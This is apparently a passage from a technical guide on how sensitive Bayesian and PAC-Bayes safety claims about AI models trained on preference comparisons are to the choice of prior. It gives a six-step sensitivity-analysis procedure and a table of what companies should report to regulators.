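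If a change of language adds 1,000 bits to a 1,000-bit description, the PAC-Bayes penalty for 100,000 comparisons rises from 0.06 to 0.08. In a Bayesian bound, the same change lowers the prior weight of the truth by a factor of 10³⁰¹, and α has to fall with it. If the rivals' descriptions lengthen equally, excluding one takes another 693 nats of evidence, or about 4.6 million comparisons when 1 in 10,000 is informative. The usual remark that description lengths in different languages differ only by a constant therefore offers little reassurance to a company with 50,000 comparisons.

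### Analysing sensitivity to the prior

A company that relies on a prior should find out how far the prior can change before the safety claim fails. It needs to choose the alternative priors before it sees the results, because priors chosen afterward can make any claim look robust.

1. List the candidate priors before looking at the data. Include different description languages, different classes of theory and at least one prior from someone who expects the model to be unsafe.
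2. List the plausible rules for how annotators choose, such as Bradley–Terry choice, random clicking in 2% of cases, and a failure to notice some kinds of harm.
3. Recompute the claim for every combination. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes this use of Bayes' rule in credal Bayesian deep learning. Ten priors and three rules give 30 results.
4. Recompute it for the equal mixture of the priors, with α reduced to match.
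5. Find the smallest change to the prior that would reverse the decision.
6. Compare the class with outside predictors, and have people label some blocked responses.

Step 5 can quickly reveal a fragile claim. In the four-theory example, the bound of 0.05 at α = 0.05 depends on excluding a theory with a posterior weight of 0.02. Multiplying that theory's prior weight by 2.6, relative to the others, would bring it into the set and raise the bound to 0.90, and the priors of two reasonable people could easily differ by that factor.

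Varying only the parameters of one prior is a much weaker check. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) varies the mean, scale and shape of a bell-shaped prior and finds almost no effect on performance. That is useful evidence for the setting it studies, but a bell-shaped prior gives some weight to every value, so data can correct it. The check therefore could not show what happens when a prior gives the true value no weight.

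The company and its regulator need not agree on a single prior, and trying to agree could be expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for one class of communication protocols, the number of bits needed to reach agreement can grow in proportion to the distance between the parties' priors times the number of possible states. It is simpler to publish the result under each party's prior, together with the information that lets others substitute their own:

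| Type of claim | What to report about the prior |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | The prior or description language, evidence that it did not depend on the data, and the penalty under each candidate |
| Credible-set bound | α, δ and their ratio α/δ, which the truth's prior weight must exceed; the bound for each combination and for the mixture; the smallest change that reverses the decision |
| Average over a prior | The result under each candidate, and the total variation distance or density ratio that the claim can tolerate |
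| Any inference about what people want | The assumed rule for how annotators choose, and the kinds of harm that their labels may not record |
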